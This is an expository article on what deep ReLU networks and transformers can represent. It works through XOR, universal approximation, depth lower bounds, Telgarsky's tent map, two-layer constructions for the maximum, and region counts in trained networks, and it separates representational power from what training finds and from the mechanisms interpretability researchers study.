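# What deep networks can represent, and what that tells us about trained networks

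## What it means for a network to be able to represent a function

A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic steps, each of which uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, which consists of the number of units, how they connect, and the operation each unit performs. The same architecture computes different functions with different weights. Its *representational power*, or expressivity, is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of the weights.

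Mathematicians can prove things about this set without training a network. Some proofs give weights that compute a particular function. Others show that no weights can compute it, or that none can in a network below a certain size. Both kinds of proof help researchers in interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its output, decide which explanations of a network are worth testing. If an explanation needs more layers than the network has, a researcher can rule it out. Concluding that a network does work in some way because a proof shows it could is a much weaker inference, and it is easy to make without noticing.

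### Feedforward networks

The basic unit of a feedforward network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers $x$, forms a weighted sum $w\cdot x + b$ (the constant $b$ is the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Most of the theory assumes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, write the whole network as

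$$h^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}),\quad h^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}),\quad f(x) = W^{(L)}h^{(L-1)} + b^{(L)}.$$

Each row of a matrix $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The final layer has no ReLU, so the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer plus a constant. Depth is the number of layers $L$, and width is the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer. Some papers count only the hidden layers, which makes their depth one smaller, so comparing a depth bound with a real model requires knowing which convention the paper uses.

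### XOR with one hidden neuron and with two

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It is about the smallest function for which a bound rules out any networks.

A network with a single hidden neuron computes $f(x,y) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+w_2y+b)+c$. No choice of weights makes $f$ higher on both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ than on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Suppose $a$ is positive. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so a higher output requires a higher value of $w_1x+w_2y$. Then $f(1,0)>f(0,0)$ requires $w_1>0$, but $f(0,1)>f(1,1)$ requires $w_2>w_1+w_2$, which means $w_1<0$. If $a$ is negative, the two inequalities flip and still contradict each other, and if $a$ is zero, the output is constant.

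The only property of ReLU this argument uses is that it is monotone, so the argument also covers Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum. According to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), the perceptron's failure on XOR played an important part in ending the first wave of AI research.

Two hidden neurons are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

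| $x$ | $y$ | XOR | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | First minus twice second | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ both compute XOR. They agree on the four binary inputs but not everywhere else. At $x=y=\tfrac12$, for example, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

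One neuron cannot compute XOR but two can, so the bound is tight. It holds only for monotone activations. *PReLU* (2024) studies a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a trainable slope. When the slope is $-1$, this function is the absolute value, and a single neuron can solve XOR by computing $|x-y|$.

### Universal approximation

Plotted against the number of ones, the formula built on $x+y$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, forming a bump. Adding up such bumps is the easiest way to see why the best-known theorem about representational power is true.

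The universal approximation theorem, in its usual form, concerns networks with one hidden layer. Take a continuous activation function $\sigma$ that is not a polynomial, a continuous target function $f$ on a closed and bounded region of the input space, and any error $\varepsilon>0$. Then for some number of neurons $n$ there are weights such that

$$\Bigl|\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\Bigr|<\varepsilon$$

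for every $x$ in the region. Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved the early versions in 1988 and 1989, and Leshno and colleagues showed in 1993 that being non-polynomial is the condition on $\sigma$ that matters. A polynomial activation of degree $m$ only ever yields polynomials of degree $m$ or less, however many neurons one adds.

For ReLU and a single input, the proof goes like this. Three neurons make a bump of height 1 at the point $c$ that vanishes outside the interval from $c-h$ to $c+h$:

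$$\frac{1}{h}\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c+h)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c-h)\bigr].$$

(With $c=h=1$ and the number of ones as the input, this is the XOR formula, except that XOR can omit the third neuron because the count never exceeds 2.) We can approximate $f$ by placing such bumps at regular spacing $h$, scaling each to the height of $f$ at its centre, and adding them. The sum joins the points of $f$ on the grid with straight lines. Because $f$ is continuous on a bounded interval, a fine enough grid brings the sum within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere.

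With several inputs, a bump in the single quantity $w\cdot x$ is a ridge that extends across the whole input space, and one hidden layer can only add ridges. These are still enough to approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Finite sums of waves $\cos(w\cdot x+\varphi)$ come as close as one likes to any such function, and each wave varies along only one direction $w$, so it can be built from one-dimensional bumps along that direction.

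The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. The guarantee holds only inside the bounded region. Far enough out along any line, a ReLU network's output follows a straight line, so it cannot match $x^2$ forever. The network also needs biases. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output whatever the width, and the output at the origin must be 0. Finally, the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while an actual model stores each number in a limited number of bits (its precision).

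The most consequential assumption is that we can choose $n$ freely. Suppose $f$ has slope at most 1 on the unit interval and we want an error of 0.1. About ten local bumps are enough, but tiling a ten-dimensional cube at the same spacing takes around $10^{10}$. This construction is crude, and a better one may need a far smaller network for a particular $f$. But no architecture can represent every function with few weights. There are $2^{2^d}$ functions from $d$ bits to one bit. An architecture with $W$ weights of $p$ bits each has at most $2^{Wp}$ settings, so to represent all of those functions, $Wp$ must be at least $2^d$. For $d=40$ and 16-bit weights, that means at least 69 billion weights. The essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* makes the same kind of count for images the size of MNIST digits (small greyscale pictures of handwritten numerals) and finds that an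 arbitrary classifier would take more bits than the observable universe contains.

The networks people train are far smaller than that and still do well, so the functions they are good at must be special in some way, and universality doesn't explain how. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials are universal approximators too, and the same essay points out that lookup tables are as well. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it gives no reason to think that training will find them, or any other particular weights.

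### Transformers

A language model is usually a transformer, and its input is a variable-length string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give a standard definition in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The model turns the token at position $i$ into a vector $x_i$ by adding a vector for the token to a vector for the position. Then it applies a fixed number of layers, each with two parts.

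Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn each $x_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is $s_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad y_i = W^{(O)}\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

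Position $i$ thus receives a weighted average of the values at all positions, multiplied by an output matrix $W^{(O)}$. This unit is called an attention head, and a layer adds the outputs of several heads. In models that generate text, a mask sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ comes after $i$. Theorists often replace this soft attention with *hard* attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. If several positions tie, one variant picks one of them and another averages over them all, and this choice can change what the model can compute.

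The positionwise layer then applies the same small ReLU network to each position separately. Both parts add their result to their input instead of replacing it (a residual connection), so each position carries a running sum through the network. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models include, and warn that it can drastically change expressivity, depending on how one models it.

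We can use a transformer as a yes-or-no device by turning the final vector at a chosen position into a probability and accepting the string if that probability is at least one half. The set of accepted strings is the *language* that the transformer recognises. For bit strings of a fixed length $N$, a single hidden layer of $N$ ReLU neurons can compute PARITY (whether the number of ones is even). *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves this with a construction in which every neuron receives the same sum of the inputs, much like the count-based solution to XOR. This construction needs a bigger network for longer strings, whereas a transformer has to handle all lengths with one set of weights. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) explains that theorists insist on unbounded length because, with a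 maximum length, every language is finite and many distinctions between classes of languages disappear.

### What people mean by a bound

An explicit choice of weights that computes a function is a *construction*. A proof that no choice of weights computes it is an *impossibility result*. Together, the two kinds of result can give an *exact characterisation* of the functions an architecture can compute. For example, Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that generate text with hard attention and no position vectors recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages that first-order logic can define using only the order of the positions.

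In the literature, "upper bound" and "lower bound" swap meanings depending on what the author is measuring. Strobl and colleagues measure expressivity, so their lower bounds are things transformers can do and their upper bounds are things transformers can't. Researchers who measure size use the terms the other way round.

| What the author measures | A network can do it | A network cannot do it |
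|---|---|---|
| Expressivity | Lower bound: two-neuron networks include one that computes XOR | Upper bound: one-neuron networks compute only monotone functions of $w\cdot x$ |
| Size | Upper bound: two neurons are enough for XOR | Lower bound: XOR needs at least two neurons |

An "upper bound on expressivity" and a "lower bound on size" are both limits on what a network can represent. The quickest way to tell a limit from a capability result is to check whether the proof constructs weights that represent the function or shows that no such weights exist.

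An upper bound on expressivity usually places everything the architecture can compute inside a larger, better understood class, often a class of functions computed by logic circuits. The architecture cannot compute anything outside that class, and may not be able to compute everything inside it. Matching upper and lower bounds give an exact characterisation only if both apply to the same model. Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, found a single logic that is an upper bound for transformers with fixed precision and a lower bound for transformers with arbitrary precision, so the two bounds do not exactly characterise either model.

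If a proof shows that no setting of a network's weights can represent a function, then a trained network that meets the proof's assumptions can't represent it either. A construction gives just one of an enormous number of possible settings, and training almost certainly finds a different one, so the construction doesn't tell us what the trained network does.

### Representing a function, learning it, and computing it by a particular mechanism

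*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into a simpler algorithm that tracks the network's internal computation. On this account, an explanation should identify both the algorithm and where in the network it sits.

The patterns that researchers look for are mostly quantities already defined above. An activation pattern records which neurons are on, or how strongly, for a given input. An attention pattern is the table of weights $\alpha_{ij}$. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often along a direction in the space of activations. A *circuit* is a subset of neurons and connections running from input to output that carries out some behaviour. None of these patterns is visible from the input-output function alone, which is why it helps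 to keep three claims apart:

1. The network can represent $f$.
2. Training finds $f$.
3. The trained network computes $f$ by mechanism $M$.

Mathematical analysis of an architecture can settle whether it can represent a function. Whether training will find that function also depends on the data, the starting weights and the optimiser. To support a claim that a particular trained network uses a certain mechanism, researchers have to examine that network's internals and test them.

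Li and Kutyniok use a standard piece of learning theory to bound the expected error of a trained network by a sum of three terms: the error of the best weights the architecture allows, a term for having only finitely many training examples, and a term for how far the optimiser stopped from the best fit to those examples. Representational power affects only the first term. The sum has no term for the mechanism inside the network, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs.

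Two networks can compute XOR with different hidden neurons. In the solution built on $x+y$, one hidden neuron outputs the number of ones, and the other outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. In the solution built on differences, one neuron outputs 1 only for "$x$ but not $y$", and the other only for "$y$ but not $x$". These pairs correspond roughly to two logical formulas for XOR that *XOR_p A maximally intertwined p-classes problem used as a benchmark* (2018) gives, $(a\lor b)\land\neg(a\land b)$ and $(a\land\neg b)\lor(\neg a\land b)$. The first network differs from its formula in using a count instead of $a\lor b$.

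These are different mechanisms, and we can tell them apart by measurement. The count-based network's hidden layer has the same activations for $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so no probe could recover from it which bit was on. The difference-based network's hidden layer keeps that information, but has the same activations for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. An *intervention*, which changes an internal activation and observes the output, also distinguishes the networks. If we force the second neuron to zero, the count-based network is wrong only on $(1,1)$, where it now outputs 2, while the difference-based network is wrong only on $(0,1)$.

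The bound for XOR is exact, and short proofs show that two neurons are enough and that fewer are not. But the bound doesn't determine which pair of quantities a trained two-neuron network computes, or ensure that training succeeds. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, and only 296 reached the very low loss the researchers required. Of those, 83 learned the difference-based solution and 34 the count-based one, up to rescaling, and most of the rest were spread over four other types.

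## Bounds for feedforward networks: depth, width and linear pieces

The proof that one neuron cannot compute XOR relied on the neuron being monotone, so it fails for two or more neurons. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and their depth and width limit the number of pieces. This limit gives the simplest size bounds for larger ReLU networks.

### Why counting pieces gives a bound

For a given input, each neuron in a ReLU network is either on and passes its weighted sum through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. Over the set of all inputs that turn on the same neurons, every layer multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network is linear there, up to an added constant. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a set an activation region. At the edge of a region, some neuron switches and the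 slope can change, but the output can't jump because ReLU is continuous.

Two neighbouring activation regions can share a linear function, for instance when a whole layer is off in both. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear pieces, so any upper bound on the number of regions also applies to the number of pieces. No network of a given size can compute a function with more pieces than that size allows, whatever its weights.

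The limit is easy to work out for a single input $x$. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, which switches at most once, at $x=-b/w$. One hidden layer of $m$ neurons therefore has at most $m$ breakpoints and $m+1$ pieces. Now add another hidden layer, with $w$ neurons. On each existing piece, the weighted sum entering a new neuron is linear, so it crosses zero at most once, and the $w$ new neurons together cut the piece into at most $w+1$ parts. After $L$ hidden layers of width $w$, the number of pieces is at most

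$$(w+1)^L .$$

In a network with many inputs, the same limit holds along any straight line through the input space.

Width is the base of this expression and depth is the exponent, which suggests that adding depth is a more efficient way to get many pieces than adding width. But the expression is only an upper bound, so proving that deep networks can have exponentially many pieces requires constructing networks that do.

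### Telgarsky's tent map

The best-known construction is Telgarsky's, from 2015. It starts with the tent map

$$T(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

on the interval from 0 to 1. $T$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, and then falls back to 0. We can think of it as folding the interval in half and stretching it to its original length. If we apply $T$ to its own output, the inner tent sweeps through the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down, so $T(T(x))$ consists of two tents side by side and has four pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces.

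Each application of $T$ takes one hidden layer with two neurons. If the neurons in one layer output $h_1$ and $h_2$, the neurons in the next compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1-4h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1-4h_2-\tfrac12)$. Ten hidden layers, with 20 neurons in total, apply $T$ ten times, which produces a zigzag with $2^{10}=1{,}024$ linear pieces. The zigzag has 1,023 breakpoints between 0 and 1, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to compute it.

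Allowing some error doesn't help the shallow network much. The zigzag has 512 peaks of height 1 and touches zero 513 times. An approximation that is off by less than $\tfrac12$ everywhere must be above $\tfrac12$ at every peak and below $\tfrac12$ at every zero, so it crosses that level at least 1,024 times. Each linear piece can cross the level at most once, so the approximation also needs at least 1,024 pieces.

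Networks of intermediate depth and width also work. $T$ composed five times has 32 pieces, and a single hidden layer of 32 neurons can compute it (one neuron for the initial slope and one for each of the 31 breakpoints). Two such layers in a row compute the full zigzag.

| Hidden layers | Smallest width the piece count allows | Width in a construction from tent maps | Total neurons in the construction |
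|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the second hidden layer. Going from five layers to ten saves no neurons at all in this construction.

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem turns the example into a general statement about depth. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) summarises the theorem as saying that, for every $k$, there is a function that a constant-width network can compute with about $k^3$ layers, but that networks with about $k$ layers need around $2^k$ neurons to approximate.

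A zigzag with slopes of 1,024 isn't a function that many people want to compute. The same trick does help with smoother functions, though. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, describe a construction by Yarotsky and by Liang and Srikant for the function $x^2$, which subtracts ever smaller zigzags from a straight line:

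$$x^2\approx x-\frac{T(x)}{4}-\frac{T(T(x))}{16}-\frac{T(T(T(x)))}{64}-\dots$$

After ten terms, the sum equals $x^2$ at every multiple of $1/1{,}024$ and joins those points with straight lines, so its error is at most $2^{-22}$, or about $2.4\times10^{-7}$. This takes about 30 neurons, with two in each layer computing the tent function and a third carrying the running sum. Any function with $p$ linear pieces has a maximum error of at least $1/(8p^2)$ when approximating $x^2$ on the whole interval, so a network with one hidden layer would need more than 700 neurons for the same accuracy.

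For networks with several inputs, Montúfar and colleagues had already shown in 2014 that the maximum number of pieces grows exponentially with depth. Their network folds each of the $n_0$ input coordinates separately. Each hidden layer uses $p$ neurons per coordinate to fold it into $p$ parts, which multiplies the number of pieces by $p^{n_0}$. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates the result as $p^{n_0(L-1)}$ pieces for a network with $L$ layers, of which $L-1$ are hidden. With $p=2$, one input and ten hidden layers, this gives 1,024 pieces, the same number as for the tent map. For some years, people often cited this exponential growth as a reason why deep networks work better than shallow ones.

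### The maximum of n numbers

Piece counting gives no useful bound for a function with few pieces. The maximum of $n$ numbers has only $n$ pieces, one for each input that could be the largest, but it has become the standard test of whether depth is necessary. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of $n$ inputs is a sum of terms of the form $\pm\max(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{n+1})$, where each $\ell_i$ is a linear function plus a constant. Therefore, if $k$ hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of $n+1$ numbers, they are enough to compute every function that a ReLU network with $n$ inputs can compute.

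The standard way to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers with a ReLU network is to compare them in pairs and repeat with the larger number from each pair. The larger of two numbers is $\max(a,b)=a+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$. Computing it takes one hidden layer with three neurons, one for $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ and two to carry $a$ through the layer as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. Each hidden layer halves the number of candidates, so the construction uses $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no ReLU network can compute the maximum with fewer.

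There was decent evidence for this. Mukherjee and Basu had shown that the maximum of three numbers needs two hidden layers, and Haase, Hertrich and Loho later proved the conjecture for all networks with integer weights. But it is false in general. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, found a formula that computes the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tournament needs three:

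$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_5)=\tfrac12\bigl(P_1+P_2+P_3+P_4+Q-R_{13}-R_{14}-R_{23}-R_{24}\bigr).$$

Here $Q=\max(2x_5,\;x_1+x_2,\;x_3+x_4)$, and $R_{ij}$ is the same maximum with $x_i+x_j$ as an extra candidate. The first of the $P$ terms is

$$P_1=\max(A,B)\quad\text{with}\quad A=\max(x_1+x_2,\;2x_5)\quad\text{and}\quad B=\max(x_1,x_4)+\max(x_1,x_3),$$

and the other three follow by symmetry, swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, or the two pairs with each other. Every term is the larger of two quantities that one hidden layer can supply, so each needs only two hidden layers, and adding the terms up costs no depth.

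To see why the formula works, suppose $x_1$ is the largest input. Then $P_1=2x_1$, and the other terms cancel in pairs, because $P_2=R_{23}$, $P_3=R_{13}$, $P_4=R_{14}$ and $Q=R_{24}$. For example, the inputs 4, 1, 3, 2 and 0 give positive terms 8, 5, 7, 6 and 5, which sum to 31, and negative terms 7, 6, 5 and 5, which sum to 23. Half the difference is 4. If $x_5$ is the largest, all nine terms equal $2x_5$, so subtracting the four negative terms from the five positive ones leaves $2x_5$, and half of that is $x_5$.

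The formula does not contradict the theorem about integer weights, because it contains a factor of $\tfrac12$. The theorem is false without the restriction to integer weights.

Bakaev and colleagues nested the formula to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers with $\lceil\log_3(n-2)\rceil+1$ hidden layers. In October 2026, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of any number of inputs, and so for every continuous piecewise linear function. The result is very new, but the paper gives two different proofs, a version of one has been verified with the proof checker Lean, and two other groups proved the same theorem at about the same time. One hidden layer is not enough even for the maximum of three numbers, so two is the minimum in general.

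With no limit on width, then, depth beyond two hidden layers never determines whether a ReLU network can compute a function. It can still determine how large the network has to be. One of the proofs by Brunck and colleagues builds the maximum from terms of the form

$$\max\Bigl(\ell(x),\;\sum_i\max\bigl(a_i(x),b_i(x)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\ell$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are linear, and leaves a remainder made of maxima of fewer numbers, which the same method handles in turn. The sum runs over up to $n!\,2^{n-2}$ terms. That makes 960 for five numbers, where the earlier formula needs nine, and about 929 million for ten. Shorter formulas may well exist.

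Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved how small such networks cannot be. His depth $k$ is the number of hidden layers plus one. For $3\le k\le\log_2\log_2 d$, a network that computes the maximum of $d$ numbers exactly must have width at least

$$0.1\,d^{\,1+1/(2^{k-2}-1)} .$$

The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, $4/3$ for three and $8/7$ for four, so the width grows faster than the number of inputs at every constant depth. The theorem holds for any weights.

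The proof removes one layer at a time. Each pair of inputs has a ridge where the two are tied for largest and the slope of the maximum changes, so there are $d(d-1)/2$ ridges. If the first hidden layer is too narrow, it misses many of them, and Turán's theorem on graphs guarantees a group of $r$ inputs for which it misses every pair's ridge. We then set all the other inputs to very negative numbers. The first-layer neurons no longer switch, so that layer is linear and we can merge it into the next. The remaining network has one layer fewer and computes the maximum of $r$ numbers. Repeating this eventually leaves a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of at least three numbers, which is impossible.

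The condition $k\le\log_2\log_2 d$ matters in practice. The bound for three hidden layers starts at $d=65{,}536$, and the bound for four starts at about 4.3 billion inputs. For two hidden layers, a separate theorem in the same paper gives a width of roughly $d^2/8$ with no such condition, and this is the case that applies to networks of ordinary size. For 1,000 numbers, it compares with the known constructions as follows:

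| Network for the maximum of 1,000 numbers | Hidden layers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament, exact | 10 | About 3,000 neurons in total |
| Bakaev and colleagues, exact | 8 | Proportional to the number of inputs |
| Any exact network with two hidden layers | 2 | Width of at least about 125,000 |
| Safran and colleagues, approximate | 2 | Width of about 1,001,000 |

The last row comes from Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, who measured error as the average squared difference over random inputs. Their network with two hidden layers has width $d(d+1)$ and can be made as accurate as one likes by using larger weights, without adding neurons. They also proved that two hidden layers need a width of order $d^2$ once the error must be below some power of $1/d$, provided the weights are at most exponentially large. Under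 these conditions, two hidden layers therefore need quadratic width even to approximate the maximum.

How a computer stores the weights also affects the depth bound. Models store numbers in binary, so every weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The two-layer construction divides by $n!$, so a computer can only approximate its weights. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert showed that if a prime $p$ divides none of the denominators in a network's weights, then the exact maximum of $n$ numbers needs at least $\lceil\log_p n\rceil$ hidden layers. Binary weights satisfy this condition with $p=3$, so with them the maximum of 1,000 numbers needs at least seven hidden layers, even if all the arithmetic is exact. The construction with eight hidden layers uses only binary fractions, so it is within one layer of the best possible.

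### What rounding does to a bound on binary inputs

Piece counting is also of little use when the inputs are bits. A network with $n$ binary inputs can receive only $2^n$ different inputs, and the number of linear pieces between those points is irrelevant. Krishnan and Mossel proved a depth bound in this setting that depends entirely on exact arithmetic.

Their function multiplies together one number for each bit that is on. The numbers are the square roots of the first $n$ primes, so for three bits the eight possible outputs are

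$$1,\ \sqrt2,\ \sqrt3,\ \sqrt5,\ \sqrt6,\ \sqrt{10},\ \sqrt{15},\ \sqrt{30}.$$

A deep, narrow network can compute this by doing one multiplication per layer. If $a$ is the product so far, $x$ is the next bit, $q$ is its prime and $M$ is a large constant, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-Mx)+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(a\sqrt q-M(1-x)\bigr)$$

equals $a$ when $x=0$ and $a\sqrt q$ when $x=1$, because the large constant switches off whichever neuron is not needed. The whole network has $n+1$ layers of constant width.

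The lower bound comes from counting paths. For any input, the output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from the inputs (and biases) to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if its starting value is 1 and every neuron on it is on, and nothing otherwise. A network of depth $d$ and width $w$ has at most on the order of $w^d$ paths, so every output it can produce is the sum of a subset of a fixed list of about $w^d$ numbers.

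The square roots were chosen so that no such short list is enough. None of the $2^n$ possible outputs is a combination of the others with rational coefficients, so any list of numbers from which we can build them all by addition must have at least $2^n$ entries. Hence

$$w^d=\Omega(2^n),$$

meaning that $w^d$ is at least some constant times $2^n$. With 100 input bits and a width of 1,024, the network needs about ten layers. If the width may only grow polynomially with $n$, the depth must grow at least about as fast as $n/\log n$. The weights can be any real numbers.

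If we round the outputs, to as many digits as we like, each one becomes a fraction and so a rational multiple of 1. The outputs that needed a list of $2^n$ numbers now need a list of one, and the argument gives no bound. No other argument could restore the bound, because the rounded function is easy to compute. Krishnan and Mossel point out that the first $N$ bits of the product are in TC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The circuit looks up the logarithm of each factor, adds the logarithms and takes the exponential of the sum.

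ReLU networks can simulate these circuits using two neurons per gate, because for a whole number $z$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is 1 if $z\ge0$ and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network of fixed depth and polynomial size can therefore compute the rounded answer, even when the number of digits grows polynomially with $n$. We can only observe a trained network's output to finitely many digits, so this bound can't rule out any explanation of what such a network does.

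Telgarsky's bound, by contrast, holds even when output errors of almost $\tfrac12$ are allowed, but it is sensitive to rounding of the input. If $x$ is a multiple of $1/1{,}024$, the tent map composed ten times returns the last of its ten binary digits. If $x$ is rounded to nine binary digits, the output is always 0, which a shallow network can compute.

A depth bound for networks with binary inputs, yes-or-no outputs and weights of limited precision would be more useful, but Krishnan and Mossel explain why there isn't one. Suppose someone proved that an explicit yes-or-no function needs a depth that grows with $n$, for all networks of polynomial width whose weights have polynomially many bits. Because ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits, this would also prove that the function lies outside TC0. Proving that for an explicit function is a long-standing open problem in circuit complexity.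 The lack of such a bound is therefore weak evidence that shallow networks can compute these functions.

### How many pieces trained networks have

The piece counts so far are maxima over all possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many activation regions a network has on average when its weights are random, as they are before training. Their theorem covers feedforward ReLU networks with $N$ neurons, $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs, one output and no shared weights, and it makes four assumptions:

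1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. The biases do too, even given all the weights and the other biases.
3. Slopes are bounded on average. If $z(x)$ is a neuron's weighted sum before its bias, then $\mathbb E\,\|\nabla z(x)\|^m\le C_{\text{grad}}^m$ for every input $x$ and every $m\ge1$.
4. The biases are spread out. Given everything else, the density of any $k$ biases is at most $C_{\text{bias}}^k$.

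Then, for any large enough cube in the input space,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\text{number of regions in the cube}]}{\text{volume of the cube}}\le\frac{(TN)^{n_{\text{in}}}}{n_{\text{in}}!}\qquad\text{if } N\ge n_{\text{in}},$$

where $T$ depends only on the two constants. Depth does not appear in the formula, although it can still affect $C_{\text{grad}}$.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. A new piece begins wherever a neuron's weighted sum $z(x)$ crosses the level at which that neuron switches. To cross it many times, $z$ has to go up and down a lot, and the level has to lie within the range where it does so. If the level is random with density at most $C_{\text{bias}}$, the expected number of crossings on an interval is at most $C_{\text{bias}}$ times the total distance that $z$ travels up and down. That distance is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$ times the length of the interval, on average.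 Adding up over all neurons gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{pieces}]\le 1+N\,C_{\text{bias}}\,C_{\text{grad}}\times\text{length}.$$

The tent-map network can have many pieces without violating the theorem because its slopes are very steep. The signal entering the tenth hidden layer has a slope of 512, which makes $C_{\text{grad}}$ huge. Standard random initialisation keeps slopes moderate in wide networks.

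Hanin and Rolnick also give a heuristic estimate, without unknown constants, that the average number of regions over the whole input space is at most about $N^{n_{\text{in}}}/n_{\text{in}}!$, which is roughly what a single hidden layer with the same number of neurons would have. For 20 neurons and one input, the estimate is 20, whereas Telgarsky's weights give 1,024 pieces. However, the heuristic assumes wide layers, and Telgarsky's network has ten layers of only two neurons each. A random network of this shape may well have fewer than 20 pieces, since the output is constant wherever both neurons in some layer are off.

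The theorem applies to trained networks only if its constants stay bounded during training, and Hanin and Rolnick say there is no general reason they must. So they trained small fully connected networks on MNIST and counted regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near $N^2/2$, as the heuristic predicts for two dimensions. It dipped slightly, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value for 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

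They then tried tasks where more regions ought to help. One was to memorise MNIST images with randomised labels, using three hidden layers of width 32. The 96 neurons should give about 96 regions along a line, and the measured number stayed close to that, rising only slightly as the network had to memorise more. By the piece count, such a network could have up to $33^3=35{,}937$ pieces along a line, and composing a 32-piece zigzag three times would give 32,768. In another experiment, the same architecture memorised random labels for random points in the plane. The number of regions started near $96^2/2=4{,}608$ and grew during training by at most a small constant factor, whatever the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights.

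These are small networks on simple tasks, and the results concern lines and planes. In the full 784-dimensional space of MNIST images, the bound for a network with fewer than 784 neurons is just $2^N$, the number of all conceivable on-off patterns, so it rules nothing out. The experiments are still fairly strong evidence against using Montúfar's exponential count to explain why deep networks work, because the networks didn't come near that count even when it would have helped.

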